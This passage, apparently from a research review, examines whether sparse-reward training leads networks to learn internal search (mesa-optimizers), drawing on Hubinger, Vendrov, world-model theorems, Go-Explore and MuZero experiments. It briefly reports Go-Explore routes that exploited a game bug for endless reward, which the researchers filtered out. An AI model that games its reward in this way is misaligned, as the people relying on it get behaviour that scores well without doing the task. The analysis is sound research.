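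Hubinger and colleagues suggest that external search could also replace learned search, but this does not follow from their formula alone. If external search at deployment adds a fixed number of bits to every instance, the total rises but the best *x* stays the same. For external search to replace learned search, extra optimization must also stop being useful at some point. Suppose that each instance needs 12 bits in the version with *N* = 100 and no fixed cost. Training alone supplies 10 bits, so the network needs learned search to supply the other 2, unless a hand-written program supplies them.

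AlphaZero uses tree search in both training and play, so it may be subject to both effects. Because the numbers in the illustration are invented, we can't use them to determine which effect is larger in practice. The illustration does show that success with external search is compatible with either effect.

### Faster feedback inside the network

Abram Demski has suggested a more direct connection between sparse rewards and mesa-optimizers. Demski asked why reinforcement learning would produce a second learning algorithm inside a network when the training algorithm outside it already learns. One possible reason was that the outer algorithm learns slowly because its rewards are very sparse. An inner learner could have its own reward function that gives faster feedback.

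For example, a network might train on many corridors, with several attempts at each and a memory that lasts between attempts. It could come to treat every junction passed as a small success and avoid turns that ended earlier attempts. It would then learn a new corridor in a few tries, before gradient descent had any rewards from the far end to use. One reader noted that the same could be true of evolution and brains, since natural selection acts on the outcome of a whole life, while an animal can learn from pain within seconds.

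But gradient descent has to build the inner learner first, and it has nothing to work from until some rewards arrive. Demski's suggestion is therefore more plausible if rewards are rare but not absent, or if training begins with easier instances. The suggestion also supports learned learning more than learned search, because a record of past results would be enough, as in the bandit problems.

Demski thought an inner learner was more likely to appear because the outer algorithm adjusts too slowly to the situation. Evan Hubinger added another reason that also does not depend on sparse rewards. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from an action only after the network has taken it, so the network itself has to work out anything about the current situation that it needs to know to choose a good action.

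When asked whether the exploration steps in reinforcement learning count as search, Shah agreed that pure reinforcement learning with a sparse reward looks like search, but doubted that it would get very far. Learning from demonstrations or from very frequent rewards looked to Shah more like following instructions. On this view, the search that finds the reward is the trial and error of training itself.

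Shah's doubt is also a problem for the original argument, which starts from a network that has succeeded. If pure sparse-reward training rarely succeeds, most of the successful networks available to study will have had help, such as demonstrations, intermediate rewards, earlier training or external search. Each of these might also reduce what the network itself has to do, so success alone does not show that the network plans.

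### Does gradient descent favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a bias toward simplicity could lead to learned search. Base optimizers tend to select simpler networks, and a procedure for finding good actions can be much shorter than a list of the actions. Their example is a single long and complicated maze. Writing down every turn would take a lot of space, while a general maze-solving procedure is fairly short. Training on that one maze might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze.

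This would connect the execution claim to learned search without any diversity, but only if the sequence is very long. The turns of the 20-junction corridor fit into 20 bits, and any search procedure is much longer than that.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov disputes the premise. The usual measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that performs a task, regardless of how long it takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is perhaps the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. People like short programs because programmers' time usually costs more than computer time, and the shortest program for a hard problem is often some kind of search.

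By contrast, gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation with a fixed budget, and has to find the best approximate solution that fits. In Vendrov's illustration, the budget is at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Search would use resources that could go to better heuristics, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent is biased strongly enough towards short descriptions to favour search anyway. The result may be a diffuse collection of heuristics, or something people have no good intuitions about.

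Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. If there are no shortcuts, search carries little or no penalty, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favor it. The adaptation claim is also strongest in these domains, so Vendrov disagrees with Hubinger and colleagues less about varied mazes than about how many real tasks resemble them.

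The first person to reply to Vendrov questioned whether a network has to use either pure search or no search, suggesting that it might learn many heuristics and use them to search much more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum and that networks may already do something like this. But Vendrov would not call a process very search-like if most of the work went into finding a good starting point, as when five steps of gradient descent follow an excellent first guess.

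John Wentworth objected to the definition, arguing that general-purpose search is anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. A person planning a trip to the shops first finds a free hour and then picks whichever shop is convenient at that time, rather than listing complete trips and scoring them. Such methods rely on heuristics and on breaking a problem into parts. Wentworth added that a search procedure can call itself on each part, so one compact procedure can handle many parts, which should make training more likely to produce it.

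Part of this dispute is about what counts as search. Vendrov's argument is strongest against a network that evaluates thousands of candidates, but a network that compares three promising routes still searches in the sense that matters for mesa-optimizers. A fixed budget also limits the alternatives to search. The network cannot store all 1.1 trillion possible answers, so it needs good shortcuts, some search, or both.

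The participants also disagreed about examples. One commenter doubted that a bundle of heuristics could build a steam engine without a long evolutionary process of trial and error. Vendrov gave more credit to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge. Vendrov also named AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as a very capable system that probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before acting. The participants even disagreed about whether AlphaZero's network searches when it runs without its tree search.

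Their disagreement about simplicity also remained unresolved. Another commenter argued that simpler behaviours correspond to more settings of the weights, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that training favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, not ones with short descriptions. *Searching for Search*, published later in 2022, concluded that researchers had very little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks and did not really know what "search" covers. General arguments about what gradient descent favours are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

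### What the world-model theorem proves

A mathematical result seems at first to support the original argument. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This world model approximates, with limited error, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

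The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and acts deterministically, so it always does the same thing given the same history and goal. A goal can consist of several subgoals in order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. For every goal up to some depth *n* greater than 1, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best agent.

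If all this holds, the agent's choices determine an estimate *p̂* of every transition probability *p*, with an error of at most

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that is optimal up to depth 51 gives an estimate of the transition's probability that is within 0.1 of the true value. If δ is 0.75, the limit on the error rises to 0.2, but increasing the depth to 201 brings it back to 0.1. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

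The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, the agent might face a door that opens with probability *p* when pushed. We let the agent choose between two goals by pressing a left or right button, then pushing the door 100 times. If it pressed left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A competent agent will press the button for the likelier outcome. If we repeat this with increasing values of *k* and the agent switches from right to left at around 70, the door probably opens about 70% of the time. We only need to see the agent's choices, not its weights.

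Richens and colleagues tested a version of this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model was still low. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error shrank at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst-case error.

The theorem's environments have no reward function, so the theorem does not involve sparse rewards. The agent must have a world model because it can achieve many goals, some with several steps. An agent that has learned one route through the 20-junction corridor does not meet the theorem's conditions, however rare its reward was. A second theorem in the same paper shows that the multi-step requirement is essential. An agent that only pursues goals it must achieve with its next action can be optimal at all of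 them without its choices giving any information about the transition probabilities.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything, and it requires success at far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on failure at each goal with a limit on average failure. Nayebi also shows that an agent with incomplete observations needs a memory that distinguishes between histories when the difference matters for its predictions.

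*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in. They have to infer it from what happens to them, so anything they know about that particular environment has to be in their memory. A network that adapts to new corridors without a floor plan would be such an agent.

Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) assumes agents are competent on average over a particular distribution of tasks, and derives only a partial world model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent isn't competent across the relevant goals, its policy can be compatible with more than one set of transition probabilities. It adds that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical transitions, such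 as bottlenecks.

A network can have a complete world model without searching, because it may not use the model to compare options. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning.

An enormous table illustrates the difference. Suppose someone uses a hand-written planner to find the best action for every combination of history and goal that the procedure tests, and stores the answers in the table. The table would pass the tests, and we could recover the transition probabilities from it by using the same bets. But choosing an action from the table only requires looking up one entry, because the planner did all the searching beforehand.

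Such a table would be far too large for any realistic task, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A network that meets the theorem's conditions must compress the information. It could do so with a world model and a planner, or perhaps with general heuristics that reflect how the environment works. Richens and colleagues note that people, too, handle some new tasks without deliberate planning, by using quick heuristics or comparing the tasks with familiar ones.

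## How did Go-Explore solve sparse-reward games, and what was left for the network to do?

Go-Explore splits a sparse-reward task into finding a route to the reward and training a network to follow it. In the version that set records on Atari games, hand-written code found the route before the network's training began.

Go-Explore's best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player collects keys and jewels in rooms full of traps and enemies. To reach the first key, the player must get down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder, all without earning any points along the way. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018).

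### Finding a route without a network

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop built around an archive of places the agent has reached. A game has too many different screens to store them all, so the code groups similar ones into cells by turning each screen grey and shrinking it until small differences disappear. The original version, in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), reduced every screen to 11 by 8 pixels in 8 shades of grey.

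The amount of shrinking matters. If every screen gets its own cell, the archive becomes unmanageable, and if all screens share one cell, nothing ever counts as new. The 2021 version keeps adjusting its settings to maximize

*O* = *H* / √(|*n*/*T* − 1| + 1)

Here *n* is the number of cells a sample of recent screens would fall into, *T* is the target number, and *H* measures how evenly the screens spread over the cells and equals 1 when the spread is perfectly even. An even spread gives *O* = 1 over exactly *T* cells and *O* = 0.5 over four times as many.

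The archive starts with a single cell, the opening of the game. The code then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell at random, with a weight of 1/√(*C* + 1), where *C* is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that visited the cell. A cell with 99 visits is a fifth as likely to come up as a cell with 3.
2. It returns to that cell by loading a saved copy of the simulator's state.
3. It takes 100 random actions from there, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous action, so that the agent tends to keep moving in one direction.
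4. It adds every new cell to the archive, along with the actions that led there and the simulator's state. If the agent reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one.

No network acts in this loop. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues compared the loop to searching a graph whose connections the algorithm doesn't know at the start and must discover by chance.

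The corridor with 20 junctions shows how much this helps. Suppose the code picks a junction uniformly from the archive, restores it and makes one random turn. With *k* junctions in the archive, it picks the furthest one once every *k* rounds on average, and the turn is correct half the time, so getting one junction further takes 2*k* rounds on average. Summing from *k* = 1 to *k* = 20 gives 420 rounds, compared with about 1.05 million tries for an agent that starts from the entrance every time. For 40 junctions, the figures are 1,640 and 1.1 trillion. Favouring rarely visited cells should reduce the number of rounds further, and always picking the furthest junction would reduce it to 40 for the corridor with 20 junctions.

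Most reinforcement-learning agents have to travel back to the furthest point they know, and they explore by acting randomly some of the time, even on the way there. An agent that knows the route but turns at random 10% of the time makes a mistake at 5% of junctions, so it would reach the last junction in a corridor of 200 about once in 27,000 episodes. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem derailment, and restoring a saved state avoids it completely.

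Some external searches would have failed. UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge even when it can plan inside the game's own simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues explained in 2019 that UCT plans afresh at every move, and that the rewards are too far away for any single round of planning to reach. Go-Explore, by contrast, keeps adding to its archive for the whole run.

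The archive also depends on a good definition of a cell. In the 2019 experiments on Pitfall, another game with very sparse rewards, the search reached about 22 rooms and found no reward when cells were based on shrunken screens. When people specified which differences between screens mattered, by defining cells by the room number and the character's position, the same algorithm found all 255 rooms and routes worth about 70,000 points.

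### Turning a route into a policy

At this point Go-Explore has a list of button presses that works only if the game unfolds exactly as it did before. The researchers tested the final agents with "sticky actions", where each frame has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's new one. They also made the agent wait a random number of frames at the start. A jump that worked in the original run may then come slightly too late.

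Ecoffet and colleagues trained a network to cope with this using a modified form of the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen had developed for learning from a recording of a human game. Practice begins just before the end of the recording, where one or two correct actions are enough to earn the reward. In the original algorithm, the starting point moves back a little each time at least 20% of attempts match the recorded score, until the network can play from the beginning. The network learns by ordinary reinforcement learning and gets no reward for copying the recording, so it can find a better strategy.

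Salimans and Chen tested the idea on a "blind cliff walk", which has the same structure as the corridor. For *N* positions, the number of steps needed to learn the walk from the starting position grows like 2^*N*. With the backward algorithm it grows only like *N*², because at every stage the agent already knows the rest of the way. Both halves of Go-Explore replace one very long problem with many short ones.

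In the 2019 experiments without game-specific knowledge, only 40% of attempts to train the network from one route succeeded, but all five attempts with ten routes did. The later version also used ten routes and sometimes let the network start from the beginning of the game.

The archive stores routes explicitly, so Ecoffet and colleagues could also remove some of them. In 2019, 57 runs completed the first level, and in 51 of them the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that kept the character in a treasure room where new gems kept appearing. The researchers filtered out these routes before training the networks.

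### Results on games and a simulated robot

The 2021 results covered eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or on which earlier algorithms had not reached human performance. The trained networks beat the average human score on all eleven and the best earlier result on ten. On the other game, Freeway, they and the best earlier algorithm both reached the maximum score. The table shows results for four of the games, with cells defined without game-specific knowledge.

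| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Routes found by exploration | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |

The network often scored more than the average route, partly because it trained on routes from ten runs and could follow the best of them, and partly because reinforcement learning is better at small improvements. On Gravitar it scored less. Training the network also took more frames of play than the exploration before it, typically 10 billion compared with 2 billion.

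When the cells included the character's position, room, level and keys, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The network still played from the screen, without this information.

The same method worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore's exploration phase found successful routes in every run, each using 20 million frames. Of the 200 training runs that followed, 198 produced a reliable policy. The reported 99% success rate is the share of these training runs that succeeded, not the share of objects that ended up on the shelf.

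Here too the cells contained useful hints, because they recorded where the gripper was, whether it was touching or grasping the object, and how far the doors and latches had moved. A person explaining the task would list these as intermediate steps, but the agent got no reward for completing them.

### What the network had to learn

Go-Explore's archive handled the discovery that the discovery claim requires, so the network only had to recognize situations on the screen, press the right buttons and recover when an action came late. Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms and traps in every episode, so a reactive policy that tolerates small disturbances may be enough.

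The game requires some actions whose benefits come much later, such as picking up a key for a door several rooms away. The backward algorithm can teach these actions without the network having to look ahead during play. By the time the network practises picking up the key, it has already learned to play the part of the game where the key is useful. Reinforcement learning can then connect the key to the later reward, and the weights store the result. Salimans and Chen describe their method as a form of dynamic programming, which means solving the last step first and using that solution to solve the step before it.

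In the 2019 experiments, networks trained on routes through the first three levels of Montezuma's Revenge completed 49.7 levels on average, and the best single run completed 1,441. These results may not show more than recall, because every level after the third is almost identical to it, apart from the displayed score and the timing of some hazards. A policy that reacts to what is on the screen could therefore repeat its behaviour from the third level indefinitely. A better test of planning would be to block a familiar passage and see whether the network finds a way around.

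The networks also improved on the routes they trained on. On Pitfall, the 2019 networks averaged 59,494 points, although none of their training routes scored more than 45,643. Trial and error during training can explain this, because the backward algorithm rewards a higher score whether or not the network followed the route.

Pitfall is also hard for a purely reactive policy because many of its rooms look nearly the same but require different actions. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected this was why they could not train networks on the full-length routes. Telling such rooms apart requires memory, but not necessarily planning. The networks had a recurrent layer, but the researchers did not know how much information about earlier rooms it stored.

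Both Go-Explore papers measure their networks' performance but do not examine them for internal plans. The scores are consistent with either a reactive policy or a network that learned some lookahead.

### Giving the network more of the search

Restoring a saved state is possible only in a simulator, and it can lead to routes that no policy could follow reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a footbridge some distance away. If the code can save its progress between cars, it will eventually find a lucky way straight across. Because this route is shorter, it replaces the footbridge route in the archive, and the network then has to learn a route that may be impossible to follow reliably.

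Policy-based Go-Explore avoids this by using a network to return to cells. The network is goal-conditioned, meaning its input includes a cell to reach as well as the current screen. It did badly in early experiments that gave it a distant cell directly, so the code looks up the stored route and gives it one nearby cell after another as its goal. The network receives a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches and 3 for the last. In the corridor, the goals would be junction 2, then junction 3, and so on.

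The network also helps to explore once it has arrived. In half of the rounds, the code gives it new goals, such as a neighbouring cell that is not yet in the archive, and in the other half the agent acts at random. At the start of training, the two methods found about the same number of cells, but by the end the network had found roughly four times as many as random actions did. It had learned reusable skills, such as getting past a particular kind of obstacle, whereas random exploration has to get past each obstacle by luck.

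This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, using cells defined with game-specific knowledge. So Go-Explore does not depend on restoring saved states. But the archive, the choice of destination and the list of intermediate goals were still hand-written or stored outside the network, which only had to get from one cell to the next.

Later versions use learned models for other decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes one that uses a learned world model to predict the value of travelling to a given goal and exploring from there. In *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), a large pretrained model chooses which archived state to return to and which actions to try, and judges whether a new state is interesting enough to keep. The original algorithm used fixed rules and random actions for all these decisions.

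*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) developed this approach for text adventures. In Zork1, one of these games, a vocabulary of 697 words and commands of up to five words allow about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs at each step, most of them meaningless. The paper's system, GLoW, keeps the five best episodes so far and asks a language model where they got stuck and which states might lead further. It then returns to one of these states and makes three attempts in a row. After each one, the model compares what happened and writes down which actions seemed to help.

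For example, several attempts might end at a troll in a cellar. The model can infer that taking a sword beforehand would help, although the game gives no points for taking it. GLoW scored about as well as the best reinforcement-learning systems, with 100 to 800 times fewer interactions with the games.

In GLoW, the language model does much of the looking ahead, but hand-written code still runs the loop, stores the states and replays the actions that lead back to them. GLoW stores what it discovers about a game as text outside the model, so without the archive and the notes, the model would be no better at the game than before it played.

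### Demonstrations, novelty bonuses and relabelling

A recorded human game can replace the archive. Salimans and Chen used a single recording of Montezuma's Revenge that scored 71,500 points, and their network reached 74,500 after about 50 billion frames of training. Human novices did the search before training, using a tool to rewind the game and correct their mistakes, which is similar to returning to a saved cell. Salimans and Chen's network was less robust than Go-Explore's, averaging about 10,000 points with sticky actions.

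Novelty bonuses are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. A common bonus is 1/√*n* for a state that the agent has visited *n* times. People write the rule for what counts as new, but no separate program searches for routes. The agent finds new states through random actions, and gradient descent makes the agent more likely to return to them. The training process therefore does more of the search than it does in Go-Explore.

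These bonuses can fail because they run out. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the first, then wanders into the second and explores all of it. By then it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the first maze, and it has already used up the bonuses that led there. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment.

Their robot experiment included a version of PPO with novelty bonuses based on the same cells that Go-Explore used. It found no reward in 2 billion frames. In all 20 runs that the researchers analysed, the arm discovered how to grasp the object at some point but rarely repeated it, which suggests derailment.

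But novelty bonuses can work on hard games, so an archive of routes is not the only way to solve them. Agent57, a system published at about the same time as the final version of Go-Explore, used novelty bonuses to beat average human scores on all 57 standard Atari games. It scored lower than Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge (9,352 against 43,791) and higher on Pitfall (18,756 against 6,954), although it trained on more frames and did not face sticky actions.

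Relabelling lets a goal-conditioned network learn from failed episodes, even if the agent has never reached the real goal. If the agent was supposed to reach junction 20 but got only as far as junction 4, the training code stores the episode as a successful attempt to reach junction 4. However, relabelling gives the agent no guidance on where to go next.

### Exploring with a single distant goal

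The clearest contrast with Go-Explore is an algorithm that uses no archive, novelty bonus or demonstration. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent one observation of the finished task, such as a block in the correct bin, and told it to reach that state in every episode. They expected this to work badly because the agent had no information about how to get there and no apparent reason to explore.

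The algorithm learns two representations, each a list of numbers. The first, φ(*s*, *a*), represents taking action *a* in state *s*, and the second, ψ(*g*), represents a state *g* that the agent might reach later. Contrastive learning trains φ(*s*, *a*) to be similar to the representations of states that followed in the same episode, and dissimilar to those of states drawn from elsewhere. The policy learns to choose actions for which the product φ(*s*, *a*)ᵀψ(*g*) is high. The method includes a form of relabelling, because it treats states that the agent happened to reach as goals for training.

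Three of the four tasks used a robot arm, which had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or push a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. Random actions solved none of the robot tasks in 75 million steps. The new algorithm first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

Well before these first successes, the arm had learned to move to different places, then to push objects, and then to pick them up. Other algorithms, including one with relabelling and one with frequent rewards designed for each task, rarely reached the goal. Giving the agent a mixture of easy and hard goals worked less well than always giving it the hard goal.

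Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, worked out why. If training makes φ(*s*, *a*) equal to the average representation of the states *s′* that tend to follow, then

φ(*s*, *a*)ᵀψ(*g*) = E[ψ(*s′*)ᵀψ(*g*)]

The policy therefore steers the agent toward states whose representations resemble that of the goal. At first, almost all representations resemble the goal's because they have not yet separated. When the agent keeps visiting an area without finding the goal, training makes the representations of states there less similar to the goal's, so the policy becomes more likely to steer the agent toward unvisited areas. After the first success, training makes the representations of states along the successful route more similar to the goal's.

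Changing the representations directly had the expected effects. When the researchers gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured to the patch, even on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it. They also moved the agent closer to the goal partway through training, and it headed for the nearest area that resembled the goal, even though the route to the goal itself was shorter.

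The exploration does not require a neural network. Bastankhah and colleagues built a version for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that stored each state's representation in a table and had a model of what each move would do, and it explored in the same way. When they replaced the representations with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, it needed about 100 times as many samples. The benefit seems to come from representing many states with a limited set of numbers, so that learning about some states affects the others.

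In the table version, the training process does the searching, because the repeated cycle of acting and updating rules out unsuccessful areas. This version has no network that could have learned to plan, so learned search cannot explain its exploration. It also has no hand-written archive for choosing where to go. A sparse-reward task can therefore be solved without an external search for routes or a planner inside the network.

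The agent did receive an observation of the final state, which Montezuma's Revenge does not provide. The method has also been less reliable without a reachable goal. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

Eysenbach and a different group of co-authors have since added explicit planning for longer tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026), they trained a simulated robot to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Two well-known novelty-bonus methods never built the eight-cube tower in a billion steps.

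Their algorithm represents each state as a point on a high-dimensional sphere and places intermediate goals between the current state and the final one. In the simplest case these lie at equal distances along the shortest arc between the two points. The full method also learns a rotation *R* that stands for one stage of progress, which allows for the fact that getting from one state to another may be easier than getting back. To decide how many intermediate goals to use, it calculates

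ℓ(*K*) = ψ(*s*)ᵀ*R*^(*K*+1)ψ(*g*)

for different values of *K* and favours those with high scores. Placing a single cube may need no intermediate goals, while a tall tower may need several. Using the same number for every task made performance substantially worse.

This planner compares different numbers of stages and then calculates the intermediate goals from a formula. It has no weights of its own and does not search through a graph of states. The researchers wrote the formula by hand, but it works only because training has arranged the states usefully on the sphere.

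## What happens when external search is removed at deployment?

Go-Explore found its routes before its network began to learn. In AlphaZero and similar systems, a tree search and a network improve each other throughout training, and the search normally keeps running when the system plays. Engineers can also switch off the search and let the network choose every action. The resulting drop in performance shows how much the network still depended on the search.

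### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called this kind of training expert iteration. The search acts as an expert whose choices are better than the network's first guesses. The network learns to imitate those choices, and the search then starts from the network's improved guesses and improves on them again.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the cycle for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. In each position, the network gives every move *a* a probability *P*(*a*). The tree search then runs 1,600 simulations. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

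*Q*(*a*) + *U*(*a*), where *U*(*a*) ∝ *P*(*a*) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and *N*(*a*) is the number of times they tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that the network likes, but gives other moves a chance as the bonus *U* for the favourites shrinks. At the end, each move's share of the visits becomes its recommended probability. (A setting called the temperature can sharpen these shares.)

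Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search runs 100 simulations and finds that the second move leads to better positions, so it visits the moves 20, 70 and 10 times. Gradient descent then pushes the network towards 20%, 70% and 10%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search can spend most of its simulations on what happens after the second move.

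The network is trained only on the final proportions and the result of the game, not on the tree itself. The loss is the same whether the network reproduces them by searching or by recognizing a pattern.

Go gives no reward until the game ends, but one of the two players always wins, so even random self-play earns rewards. This makes discovery much easier than in Montezuma's Revenge. Board games are a better test of the adaptation claim because almost every game soon reaches a position that the network has never seen.

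### Switching search off in MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks. Two were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and a third was Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman with a new maze in each episode. Three involved controlling simulated bodies: a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), a running cheetah and a humanoid that has to stand up. The last two were Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. They could switch tree search on separately for computing learning targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions at evaluation. They trained each variant ten times on each task.

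As described earlier, either use of search in training raised the median score from 46.7% of full MuZero's to about two thirds, and using search for both raised it to 90.3%. This last variant was trained like full MuZero and differed only in acting without search at evaluation, so removing search at deployment typically lowers the score by the remaining 9.7 percentage points.

The cost varied greatly between tasks. The table shows scores without search at evaluation, as percentages of full MuZero's.

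| Task | Search for both | Search for targets only | Search for training data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |

Search at evaluation strongly improved performance only in Acrobot and Go. Without it, the Go agent's win rate against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, fell from 72% to 40%. The share of Sokoban levels solved fell only from 97% to 85%, although Sokoban looks like a planning task and a wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

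Sparse rewards do not explain why some agents trained with external search still need it at deployment and others don't. Acrobot and Hero both have sparse rewards, but without search the Acrobot agent lost two thirds of its score and the Hero agent lost nothing.

The search used in training also didn't have to be deep. When the researchers limited the tree to two steps during training, the resulting policies still performed reasonably well without search, even in Sokoban and Go. A shallow search can account for distant consequences because it uses the network's value estimates, which training has gradually adjusted to reflect later rewards. A policy may therefore choose a move for its effects 30 steps later, even though neither the policy nor the search used to train it ever simulated all 30 steps.

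Search at deployment also depends on the network. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator, when breadth-first search replaced MuZero's tree search. Breadth-first search tries all actions at one depth before going deeper, regardless of the probabilities the policy assigns them. In Sokoban, five steps of this search try each of the five possible actions once, and picking the one with the highest estimated value worked much worse than using the policy alone. The value estimates were probably poor for actions the policy rarely took, so the search kept choosing actions whose values were overestimated.

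External search could not make up for a network that had seen too little variety, even in unfamiliar mazes, where it should have been most useful if search mainly helps with new task instances. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. A perfect simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze.

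Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. A high score without search is therefore weak evidence of learned planning, because the task might not have needed much planning. Their experiments also covered only one task at a time, mostly with full information and predictable outcomes.

### Dreamer plans only during training

Dreamer, a system that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't search at deployment. It learns a model of its environment from experience, then trains its policy on sequences of events simulated with this model. When training in a maze, it would simulate the next several moves, estimate the value of where they lead, and adjust the policy's weights to choose better moves in similar situations. At deployment, the policy network outputs an action without simulating alternatives. Part of the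 model still runs, but only to keep track of the current situation.

Dreamer uses background planning. Unlike expert iteration, it has no tree search that recommends better actions for the policy to copy. The policy chooses the actions in the imagined sequences, and training improves those choices by gradient descent through the learned model. Dreamer's success is evidence that planning during training can produce a good policy that acts without an external planner, but it doesn't show whether the policy network has learned any search of its own.

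### The dispute about chess

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that chess, Go and shogi were already too varied for training alone to handle, which was why the best programs searched while playing. They then considered training a straightforward DQN agent to play chess well. A DQN agent learns from rewards to predict the value of each action, and picks the action with the highest prediction. They guessed that such an agent would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, assuming reasonable limits on computation.

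The last condition came from Rohin Shah's objection that a large enough DQN agent could store the best move for every position in a table. Shah also disagreed with the guess itself, and suspected that a very large collection of heuristics could play chess well. A small hand-written tree search would improve any such network, so the best program for a given amount of computation would probably combine the two. But that would not mean the network had to search internally.

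One of the paper's authors replied that AlphaZero without its tree search was very good but not superhuman, and suspected that its network already did some search. The network would have to do more search to match the full system. Shah, by contrast, predicted that if a network was doing something like tree search, a larger network with the same training might stop doing so. Both expected larger networks to play better, so playing strength alone cannot show which of them is right.

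The hash-function game described earlier shows that heuristics are not enough for every task. In its one-player version, a program that computes the results of ten different letter sequences in advance will find a winning one about 99.9% of the time. Heuristics have no known pattern to exploit in this game, unlike in chess, which has many.

### How well do networks play without search?

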